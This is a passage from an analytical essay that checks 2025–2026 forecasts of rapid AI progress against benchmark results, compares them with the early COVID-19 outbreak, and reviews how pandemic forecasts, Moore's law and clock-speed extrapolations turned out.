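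Hassabis and Legg's forecasts stop at human-level ability and don't depend on the automated research loop. Hassabis would test for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. His forecast dates for AGI have moved closer during 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, reports that in April he said AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. By June he was saying three to five years, and in October two to three.

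The sceptics object to different steps in the argument. Naam disputes the first because his comparison of benchmarks with company records implies that a higher score brings much less useful labour than it seems to. Tadepalli doubts how much labour Anthropic has gained and whether efficiency is improving fast enough, and does not expect superintelligence in 2027, but has not offered another date. Erdil is sceptical mainly by comparison with Kokotajlo, since he gives the explosion a 20% probability and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Both men agreed that the difference isn't huge and that even 20% calls for a plan. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

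## The comparison with the early weeks of COVID-19

Two widely read essays made the case for rapid AI progress without any growth equations. Both compared people who doubt such progress with people who dismissed COVID-19 in February 2020.

### Schrittwieser and Shumer

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who previously worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. He recalled that politicians and journalists had treated the pandemic as a remote or local problem long after the growth in cases made its scale predictable. He saw the same mistake in people who notice that AI makes errors and conclude that it will never do a job properly, or who notice little difference between two models and conclude that progress has stopped.

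Schrittwieser's evidence came from METR's chart and from GDPval, an OpenAI test with tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. Professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results, won or tied nearly half of the comparisons. Schrittwieser thought it would be extremely surprising if such long-running trends suddenly stopped, and he used them to make three predictions with dates.

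Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. He published his essay on X on February 9, 2026, and Fortune published a shorter version two days later as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). By then the original had 65 million views, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

Shumer, writing for friends and family outside the industry, said that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID. He relied mainly on his own experience of describing an app, leaving his computer for four hours, and coming back to finished software that was usually perfect. In the longer version, which SeanZoR (2026) summarised in *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer also extrapolated METR's chart and repeated a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI smarter than almost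 all humans at almost all tasks was on track for 2026 or 2027. Such AI would be a little short of superintelligence, which has to beat the best experts.

Both authors work for companies that profit when people take AI seriously, which was not true of most people who warned about the virus. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October to expect rapid change. He then acknowledged a similar conflict in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), calling himself both a narrator of events in AI and a principal agent behind them. People in these positions also see new models early, so their financial interest is a reason to check their predictions rather than ignore them.

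### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser: models can work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Right at 50% success on METR's tasks, probably wrong at 80% |
| Schrittwieser: at least one model matches human experts across many industries | End of 2026 | Right on GDPval, wrong on tests closer to real projects |
| Schrittwieser: models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
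| Shumer: whatever AI half-manages now, it will do nearly perfectly | August 2026 | Wrong |
| Shumer: AI could be capable of causing massive disruption | End of 2026 | Too vague to grade |
| Shumer, longer version: AI works alone for days, then weeks, then on month-long projects | Early 2027, 2028 and 2029 | Ahead of schedule on METR's tasks |

Schrittwieser's eight-hour day could mean eight hours of unsupervised running or, as on METR's chart, a task that takes a person eight hours. He was right on METR's measure. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when he wrote, so the horizon had to double 1.8 times to reach eight hours. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days, and at that rate models would reach eight hours in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 probably reached it in February, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR added in May had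 a horizon of at least 16 hours.

Even a forecaster who knew the chart well was too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the best model at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure, about a working week, is close to that 40-hour mark.

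The prediction looks worse if a model must do a day's work reliably, or if the work must consist of real tasks. The 80% horizon has usually been a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizon, so a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would manage only about three or four hours at 80%. Even in October, agents at OpenAI finished only 35% of real four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

A newer test, ORGWorld, is closer to what an employer would mean by a day of work. It simulates nine-hour workdays in which AI agents' responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, completed 69.6% of the days (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. If completing more than half of such days counts as success, at least one model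 now meets the standard, some months after Schrittwieser's deadline.

His prediction for the end of 2026 came true ahead of schedule on the test he had cited. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had won or tied about 71% of GDPval's comparisons. GDPval has since become less useful for tracking the best models, because OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra, an omission noted in an October EconoTimes report on the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores. GDPval was also a lenient test of expertise, since the model received the materials for each task at the start and had to produce only one finished piece of work.

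Tests that resemble whole projects give much lower scores. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. On GDPx, a set of very hard tasks in 11 fields including law, finance and chip design, the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). That score is harder to interpret, because human experts might not do better on such hard tasks.

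In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School asked whether the model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, which is almost exactly Schrittwieser's question. He answered "almost", with important gaps inside many tasks. That fits Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Mollick's answer therefore seems about right for single, clearly described pieces of work, but too generous for whole jobs.

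Shumer's clearest prediction was a rule of thumb that if AI "kind of works" on something today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. In March, OpenAI's agents kind of worked on two- to four-hour tasks, finishing 23% of them without help. Seven months later they finished 46%, which is a rapid improvement but still far from perfect.

His extrapolation of METR's chart, by contrast, was too slow. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025. With a doubling every seven months, that would grow to 16 hours after one year, 54 after two and 177 after three, which matches the days, weeks and month in SeanZoR's summary. The best models reached about 40 hours within a year, which fits a doubling every four months. Shumer had mentioned the faster pace as a possibility, but the dates in his essay, which many readers found alarming, fit the slower one.

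Three years before Shumer's date, AI could already complete some month-long software projects whose results a program could check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described demonstrations in which AI finished work that would take a person months or years. These were selected successes, so they don't give a success rate.

### What the comparison supports

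Both essays make roughly the same argument:

1. AI's abilities are growing exponentially.
2. A quantity that grows exponentially looks small until shortly before it is very large.
3. Sceptics judge AI by what it can do now, as people in February 2020 judged the virus by the number of cases.
4. The sceptics are therefore wrong about AI, as others were about the virus.

The argument is right that when something doubles every few months, its present level is very weak evidence about its level in two years. Someone who said in November 2025 that no AI could do a week's software work was correct, but would have been wrong a year later. In February, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI, and it failed all of his tasks. By October, Hong and colleagues found that the best models met 65% of the criteria on a wider set of Epoch AI's work. Part of that change comes from counting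 criteria instead of whole tasks, but February's failures would still have been a poor basis for a forecast.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski suggests that people who are reluctant to imagine exponential growth are also reluctant to remember that they failed to imagine it. The remedy is to write predictions down and compare them with what happens. Schrittwieser did this, and his short list of dates is more useful than most of the commentary on either essay.

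But the sceptics may still be right, even if their argument is bad. Forecasting superintelligence from METR's chart requires assuming that the growth will continue for long enough and that the growing quantity leads to superintelligence. The history of COVID-19 supports neither assumption. COVID-19 is also a selective precedent, because it is an outbreak that kept growing. SARS cases multiplied in early 2003 too, and the same reasoning would have predicted a pandemic, but health authorities contained the disease that summer after about 8,000 cases.

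Not all sceptics reason from AI's present level. Naam accepts the benchmark trend but disputes its relevance to real work, and Tadepalli doubts that the research loop is strong enough to produce superintelligence in 2027. Neither fits Shumer's view that anyone who still doubted AI's progress had not used the current models, had a reason to play them down, or was remembering 2024. Comparing them to people who ignored the early rise in COVID-19 cases does not address their objections, because they have studied the AI trend and drawn a different conclusion from it.

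The essays' defenders mostly make a more modest claim. Dimension AI Technologies' *Something Big Is Happening* supported Shumer's urgency because paid models had become far better in eighteen months and public opinion had not caught up. Mowshowitz, who probably gives the best version of the argument, points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date of superintelligence a great deal, so a plan is bad if it either assumes that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 or works only if it does. To accept this, one only needs to think that the curve might continue.

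Shumer told readers to spend an hour a day using AI, build up savings and be careful with new debt. This advice is sensible even if his dates are off by a decade.

### Where AI and the virus differ

Epidemiologists knew that COVID cases were multiplying because each infected person passed the virus to several others and almost nobody was immune. They therefore had reason to expect more growth unless people's behaviour changed. The growth in time horizons, by contrast, is a pattern observed in test results. More computing power, better methods and reinforcement learning all contribute to it, and any of them could slow. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November, so the slowdown has not come yet,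 but the prediction also covers 2027.

Davidson's research loop is the closest thing AI has to contagion. If the loop is strong enough, growth will feed on itself much as an epidemic does. The comparison therefore depends most on the loop's strength, and researchers' estimates fall both above and below the critical value at which this would happen.

The two processes also run at different speeds. As Kucharski notes, ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows that much in a month. An AI time horizon takes three years if it doubles every 3.6 months, and nearly six years if it doubles every seven months. Forecasters have had time to watch the AI trend, argue about it and revise their dates, which was hardly possible in February 2020. A strong feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, would remove much of that advantage.

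Case counts missed many infections, but it was clear what they measured, and twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many people needing hospital beds. METR's time-horizon scale has no such fixed meaning. Fithian found that equal multiples on it are not equally hard for AI, and METR warns against speculating about what a horizon of months or years would bring. Nobody has an equivalent of the hospitalisation rate for converting a time horizon into jobs lost or research automated.

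In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology talk show TBPN, objected that the pandemic was never going to stay exponential, because a virus runs out of people to infect and infections follow a logistic curve. This is true but only slightly weakens the comparison. In February 2020, billions of people could still be infected, and hospitals could fill up long before growth slowed. For AI, too, whether progress has a limit matters less than whether that limit is above or below superintelligence.

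Nobody knows where that ceiling is, and METR's data doesn't show it. Coogan suggests energy as a limit and estimates that humanity could use up to 15 orders of magnitude more of it on AI, or about 50 more doublings, if it captured all the sun's output. This reveals little about the limit on ability, because we don't know how much intelligence that energy could produce, and shortages of chips, data or good ideas could stop progress much sooner. Coogan expects a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

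He argues more convincingly that exposure to AI varies by occupation. Anyone could catch the virus, so it made sense to warn everybody, whereas coding agents matter enormously to programmers and, for now, much less to surgeons or schoolteachers. He also cites strong hiring in January, when US employers added 130,000 jobs and economists had expected 65,000. That figure is weaker evidence, because relying on it means judging a growing technology by its present effects, a habit the essays criticise.

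### Choice and slow adoption

Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, centre their reply, *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing…* (2026), on the argument that people choose to use AI, whereas a virus spreads without anyone's consent. They see a contradiction in Shumer's essay, which places the future in the hands of a few hundred researchers but also describes building whole apps from a few sentences, as anyone now can. They also think that invoking a pandemic frightens people and encourages legislators to restrict a useful technology. They would prefer tax credits for AI training and laws like Montana's that limit interference with people's use of computing.

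Being able to choose protects people less than Chilson and Frazier suggest. An illustrator whose clients switch to AI has not consented to the change, and being able to build an app doesn't give anyone a say in what the next model can do. Their worry about fear bears on how people should talk about AI, not on whether the forecast is right. They also accuse Shumer of encouraging people to become "preppers rather than creators", but he spends much of the essay urging readers to use AI and build things with it.

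A stronger objection is that organisations change slowly. Nicolle Weeks, who handles AI communications at the insurer Manulife and writes a newsletter about AI at work, accepts that capabilities are advancing fast. But she argues in *Fact checking AI claims* that COVID forced the whole world to respond at once, while companies take years to adopt AI. Morgan Stanley took from 2021 to 2023 to bring an AI assistant to its financial advisers. In a PwC survey of chief executives that Weeks cites, 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return, and only 12% had both higher revenue and lower costs.

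Weeks draws on the OECD for a rough timetable: one to two years for software, customer service and marketing, three to five for finance and legal research, and five to ten or more for healthcare, education and skilled trades. The slower fields need regulatory approval, clear liability and people's trust, which better models don't automatically bring. Weeks's claim in February that AI progress itself was hitting "physical walls" is less well supported, because both METR's measurements and the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen quickly since.

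Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published ten months before Shumer's essay. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, rather than a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They argue that new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each come at their own pace, and that adoption can go only as fast as people, firms and laws can change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and work around electricity. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption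 further.

OpenAI found that weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, according to Newsroom America. That is a doubling every 3.9 months, about as fast as METR's horizon. Technical departments led the increase, and OpenAI linked gains on benchmarks to faster growth in use. The figure excludes companies that haven't adopted AI and counts requests rather than useful results, so it is compatible with PwC's finding that most investors in AI had yet to see a return. But it suggests that adoption can speed up considerably once a firm has the tools.

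Slow adoption is a good reason to reject the image of a world transformed in three weeks, and Shumer conceded that the effects would take some time to spread through the economy. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an early date for superintelligence, because the research loop requires adoption only by the company that builds the model. That company's researchers can start using a new model without a sales process and with few regulators to satisfy. The supply of computing power for experiments could hold the loop back, as could the hard-to-specify work between tasks that Narayanan expects people to keep doing.

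## How forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic turned out

People who compare AI with the early weeks of COVID-19 usually recall one correct forecast, that cases would keep multiplying. Forecasters made hundreds of thousands of other predictions during the pandemic, and researchers have since checked many of them against the reported numbers.

### Why epidemics grow exponentially and why they stop

The standard model of an epidemic, the SIR model, divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered or dead (R). While everyone else is susceptible, each infectious person infects β others a day. A share γ of infectious people recover or die each day. The number of infectious people therefore changes at this rate:

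growth rate of I = β × S/N − γ

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the growth rate is β − γ. As long as that rate stays constant, infections grow exponentially with a doubling time of

d = ln 2 / (β − γ)

Suppose people are infectious for seven days on average (γ = 0.143) and each infects 0.374 others a day. Infections then grow at a rate of 0.231 a day, doubling every three days. A country of 330 million people with 100 infections on March 1 would have about 102,000 by March 31, after ten doublings. If infections kept doubling at that rate, they would exceed the country's population around May 5 and the world's around May 19.

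Immunity would stop the growth before then. The ratio β/γ, here 2.6, is the basic reproduction number, R0, the number of people each case infects at the start. Growth stops once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, which is 62% in this example. But immunity has little effect until late. When a tenth of the population has been infected, infections still double every 3.6 days. The naive extrapolation reaches that point only ten days before its total exceeds the population.

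People can also lower β by meeting less often, which works much sooner. Halving contacts in the example lengthens the doubling time from 3 days to 16, so infections grow about fourfold in a month instead of a thousandfold. Cutting contacts by 62% stops the growth when hardly anyone is immune.

Changes in behaviour ended the first wave in Wuhan. According to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*, the number of people each case infected peaked at 3.86 on January 23, 2020, the day the city's lockdown began, and fell below 1 on February 8. The median doubling time rose from 3.6 days to 103.9. By mid-March the city had about 3 confirmed cases per 1,000 residents. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimated that Wuhan had detected only 5% of its infections in January. Even at that detection rate, only about 6% of the population would have been infected by mid-March,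 too few for immunity to have ended the wave. Anyone forecasting the epidemic therefore had to forecast how people and governments would react to it.

### The doubling time in Wuhan

The earliest estimates of the doubling time in Wuhan were six to seven days. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) estimated 2.3 to 3.3 days in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reviewed 11 studies, whose mean estimates ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days.

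Some of the estimates of slow growth relied on cases found in Wuhan before January 4, when few doctors were looking for the disease. Others relied on the small number of infected travellers found abroad. Sanche and colleagues instead used the dates when the first infected people from Wuhan reached 26 other provinces, along with mobile-phone data on how many people had travelled there. Those provinces were already screening arrivals, so changes in testing distorted the dates less. Reported deaths in Hubei, Wuhan's province, also grew too fast to fit the slow estimates.

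The choice of doubling time greatly affected forecasts. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Shefrin, 2020) reports that confirmed US cases rose from 69 to 164,620 during March. The table shows the forecast that each of three doubling times would have given on March 1.

| Doubling time | Forecast of confirmed US cases at the end of March |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,500 |
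| 3 days | 89,000 |
| 2.4 days | 530,000 |

### What simple extrapolation got right

The forecast using a three-day doubling time came within a factor of two of the number reported at the end of March. That was partly luck, because wider testing also pushed up the count, but the forecast was far better than any linear forecast from 69 cases. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, assumed only that past patterns would continue. They correctly forecast a further rise in confirmed cases and warned that the risks of forecasting too low and too high were far from equal.

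Extrapolation was also useful to hospitals. In Lombardy, COVID-19 patients filled about half of all intensive-care beds within 18 days of the first such patient, according to *The effects of containment measures in the Italian outbreak of COVID-19*. When demand doubles every three days, a half-full ward fills in three days, and adding 50% more beds delays that by less than two days. *Use of critical care resources during the first 2 weeks* describes a model that predicted Italy would run out of intensive-care beds by mid-April. On March 1, the government ordered an increase in beds.

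Countries with later outbreaks could use Italy's to forecast their own. *Navigating hospitals safely through the COVID-19 epidemic tide* found that Germany's case count was ten days behind Italy's. This gave German hospitals a reasonable forecast for the next week or two. The study's projected peak on April 7 was more speculative, because it assumed that Germany's outbreak would slow as the one in the Italian province of Lodi had.

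In the United States, the three-day rule soon failed because Americans had begun to stay at home. It implied 5.3 million confirmed cases by April 15, nearly nine times the actual count of 609,516. Two weeks earlier, it had been accurate to within a factor of two over a whole month.

### IHME's forecasts of US deaths

The US forecast that the White House cited most came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME's first model fitted an S-shaped curve to the cumulative deaths in each state, rather than simulating how people infect one another. It used data from Wuhan, where the first wave was already over, to estimate how distancing would change the curve. The curve was symmetrical, so the model predicted that daily deaths would fall as fast as they had risen.

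IHME several times revised its forecast of how many people in the US would die of COVID-19 by August. Dyer reported the May 4 revision in *Covid-19*, and IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020) gave the May 20 revision.

| Date of forecast in 2020 | Forecast deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| April 15 | 60,308 | – |
| May 4 | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
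| May 20 | 143,357 | 115,378–207,364 |

By May 6 the country had reported 69,925 deaths, so the death toll passed the April forecast within three weeks. In the March forecast, daily deaths fell below 10 by early June. In early May about 1,900 people were still dying each day.

*Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* gives 199,213 deaths by September 21. If about 1,000 people a day died in the preceding weeks, the total was around 150,000 in early August and 180,000 at the end of August. Both totals are about twice the March forecast and close to or above the top of its range.

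IHME blamed the increase mainly on its incorrect assumption that every state would keep strict distancing until at least the end of May. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends the model on these grounds, arguing that IHME projected what would happen if distancing continued, and that critics mistook this conditional projection for a forecast of what would actually happen. This defense is partly fair, but IHME described its aim as producing "the best possible predictions".

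The defence also can't explain why IHME was so often wrong about the next day. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked IHME's early next-day forecasts and found that deaths fell outside the 95% range in 51 to 76% of states, when about 5% would be expected. Sanche and colleagues put the average time from first symptoms to death at 16 days, so a state's decision to reopen could hardly have affected its deaths the next day. IHME had been far too confident. In April its ranges contained the outcome much more often, but largely because IHME had widened them, and its central forecasts were no more accurate. KQED quoted Britta Jewell of Imperial College London and colleagues, who had warned that the "appearance of certainty is seductive" in the model's precise-looking numbers.

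### Many models and one ensemble

IHME's model was one of dozens submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Their baseline model predicted as many deaths as in the latest week, with a range based on past weekly changes.

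Nine models did no better than this baseline, and the worst had about three times its error. The Hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts each week, had 39% less error than the baseline and was the most accurate overall. It was rarely the best model for a particular state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, which no individual model did. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with 59% for IHME's later model and 31% for the worst model.

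The best individual model was almost as accurate as the ensemble, with 37% less error than the baseline. However, nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be, and different models did best in different phases of the pandemic. Combining them all meant that public-health agencies didn't have to choose one.

Accuracy fell quickly as the forecast horizon lengthened. The table shows average error on the study's scoring rule, which penalises forecasts for wide ranges and for outcomes outside those ranges.

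| Forecast | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Models that beat the baseline | 24.9–34.3 (11 models) | 39.9–65.2 (19 models) |

Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week, mostly because they had not allowed enough for new increases in deaths.

Deaths are probably easier to forecast than cases, because they follow infections by several weeks and can be predicted partly from recent case counts. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of case models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same, and a third did no better than a straight-line forecast. Ensembles had no general advantage in forecasting cases.

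### Experts and laypeople

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults four questions about the pandemic up to the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). Participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' ranges that were right | Laypeople's ranges that were right |
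|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |

The experts did better than laypeople on every question, but they were still overconfident and expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred. Laypeople underestimated infections by a factor of 25 but thought the virus was more than three times as deadly as it was. These errors partly cancelled out, so their forecast of deaths makes their understanding of the epidemic look better than it was. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and most were statisticians or mathematical modellers, so the results may not apply to governments' scientific advisers.

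Recchia and colleagues also cite a German survey from mid-March 2020, in which laypeople estimated how many people would die of COVID-19 in Germany by the end of the year. The death toll passed their median estimate 16 days later.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies that compared people's combined short-term COVID-19 forecasts with those of models. People tended to predict cases more accurately, but the combined models were more accurate on deaths.

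### Projections that people acted on

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 2.2 million US deaths if nobody did anything to contain the virus. By March 29, Shefrin writes, the White House had accepted this as the likely toll without containment. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) reports that the country eventually had more than one million deaths. Because these occurred with distancing and vaccines, and over a much longer period than a single uncontrolled wave would have lasted, they can't show whether the projection was right.

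The projected 2.2 million American deaths would result if, for example, about 75% of 330 million people caught the virus and 0.9% of those died. A share of 75% is plausible for an uncontrolled epidemic, because many people are still infectious when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold, and they go on to infect others. The fatality rate is also plausible, since Recchia and colleagues used 1.2% for the UK. However, that estimate also came from Imperial, so it is not an independent check.

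Imperial's later forecasts were meant to predict what would actually happen, and they did poorly. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, found that Imperial's July 2020 forecasts of deaths were typically 48% too high after six weeks. Friedman and colleagues work at IHME, whose own model did best in their comparison at twelve weeks, but they published their data and code, so others can check the comparison. They think transmission models tend to forecast too many deaths because exponential growth rarely lasts once people and governments react to it.

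*MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* explains that a dire prediction can lead people to change their behaviour, which reduces infections and makes the prediction look wrong. A public-health forecaster would be glad to be wrong in this way. But this possibility also gives anyone who forecast too many deaths an excuse, so it matters whether they stated their assumptions beforehand.

Optimistic forecasts can also be self-defeating. Shefrin argues that IHME's April forecast of 60,308 deaths helped those who wanted to relax restrictions. States then reopened, although the forecast had assumed that distancing would continue. It is hard to tell how much IHME contributed, because political and economic pressure to reopen was already strong, and its director had publicly warned against reopening too soon.

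### Exponential growth bias

Many people underestimated the virus because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to see compounding growth as closer to linear than it is. Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020 (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

In one study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. Simply not knowing how many cases there were doesn't explain this, since their early guesses were too high.

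Participants in another experiment all knew the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Half then guessed the number 15 days later. The others first guessed the number at four points in between, three days apart, and their final guesses were 173% higher. They also supported social distancing more, which suggests that the bias affected people's political views as well as their estimates.

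People's estimates also depend on how growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants who were told that cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median estimate of 15,000, when the correct answer was about one million. Those who were told that cases were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate, gave a median estimate of 256,000. Participants did worst when asked how many infections would be prevented by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. Their median answer was 8,600, when the correct answer was about 986,000.

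A forecaster could avoid the bias and still make a bad forecast. Someone who understood compounding but kept assuming a three-day doubling time would have had a forecast that was far too high by mid-April.

### Direction, timing and final size

Forecasters were mostly right about the pandemic's direction when a trend was well under way, but much less reliable when it was about to change. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's four-week forecasts were worst for early December 2020, during the winter surge. Cramer and colleagues caution against judging models only on such moments, because that would favour a forecaster who constantly predicts dramatic changes.

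Timing was harder to predict. Friedman and colleagues tested how well models predicted when daily deaths would peak. The median error was 13 days for forecasts made one week ahead and 30 days for those made eight weeks ahead. The predicted peaks were usually too early. A hospital with a good estimate of its total number of patients could still be wrong by a month about when it would need the most staff.

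Forecasts of cumulative deaths look better over a few months. Models released in July 2020 had a median error of 1.8% after one week and 24.6% after twelve. These percentages make the models look better at predicting new deaths than they were, because the cumulative total includes deaths that had already happened when the forecast was made. Errors also varied by region. After six weeks they were 6.3% in high-income countries and 34.8% in sub-Saharan Africa, where forecasters often had to predict whether a large outbreak would happen.

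Hardly any early forecasts came close to the pandemic's final size. One exception was an analysis from early April 2020, described by Shefrin, that combined epidemiology with economics. It forecast 500,000 to 1.5 million US deaths, depending on how strictly the country contained the virus. The eventual toll of more than one million falls within that range, but the range is wide, and one success among hundreds of models may be luck.

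## How extrapolations of Moore's law, solar power and aircraft speed turned out

Epidemics rarely grow exponentially for more than a few weeks, because people soon change their behavior in response, but some technologies have improved exponentially for decades. Computer chips are the best-known example, and people who expect AI trends to continue often cite them. Aircraft speed also rose for more than sixty years before it stopped increasing.

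### Moore's law

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on the most economical chip would reach 65,000 by 1975. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon but raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, so the cost per component is lowest at some number in between. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years. He based the forecast on just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

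Moore's forecast was very good. The number doubled nine times in the ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, about one doubling fewer than he predicted.

In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, tried to explain why the trend had lasted. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he split the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger, finer lines had made them 32 times denser, and better circuit design accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. He thought chip size and density could keep increasing, but design could add at most another factor of four because the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space. Size and density alone would have produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

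That rate lasted. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, calculated that the number of transistors on Intel's new processor designs had doubled every 1.96 years since the company's first microprocessor. A 1975 forecast that kept to yearly doubling would have been too high by a factor of about 8,000 by 2001.

Moore predicted the new slope correctly, but the slowdown came sooner than he expected. He had expected a type of memory chip called a charge-coupled device to use up the last gains from design over several years. According to Mollick (2006), those chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate prediction only because people kept revising it. They also changed which chips they counted, favouring memory chips in the late 1970s because these were the densest.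 Chip makers then used the law to set production goals, which helped make it come true.

### Clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. In 1989 Intel forecast that processors in 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz. This was far too low, because clock speeds rose 50-fold in about a decade. In February 2001 Intel's Gelsinger forecast that by 2010 processors would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz.

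This time the forecast of clock speed was far too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares two Intel desktop chips from 2004 and 2014. The newer one had about 1.4 billion transistors, up from 125 million, but its top speed of 4.4 gigahertz was only slightly higher. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows the effect on ordinary programs that do one thing at a time. Computers ran them over 50% faster each year until about 2004, but improved much more slowly after that.

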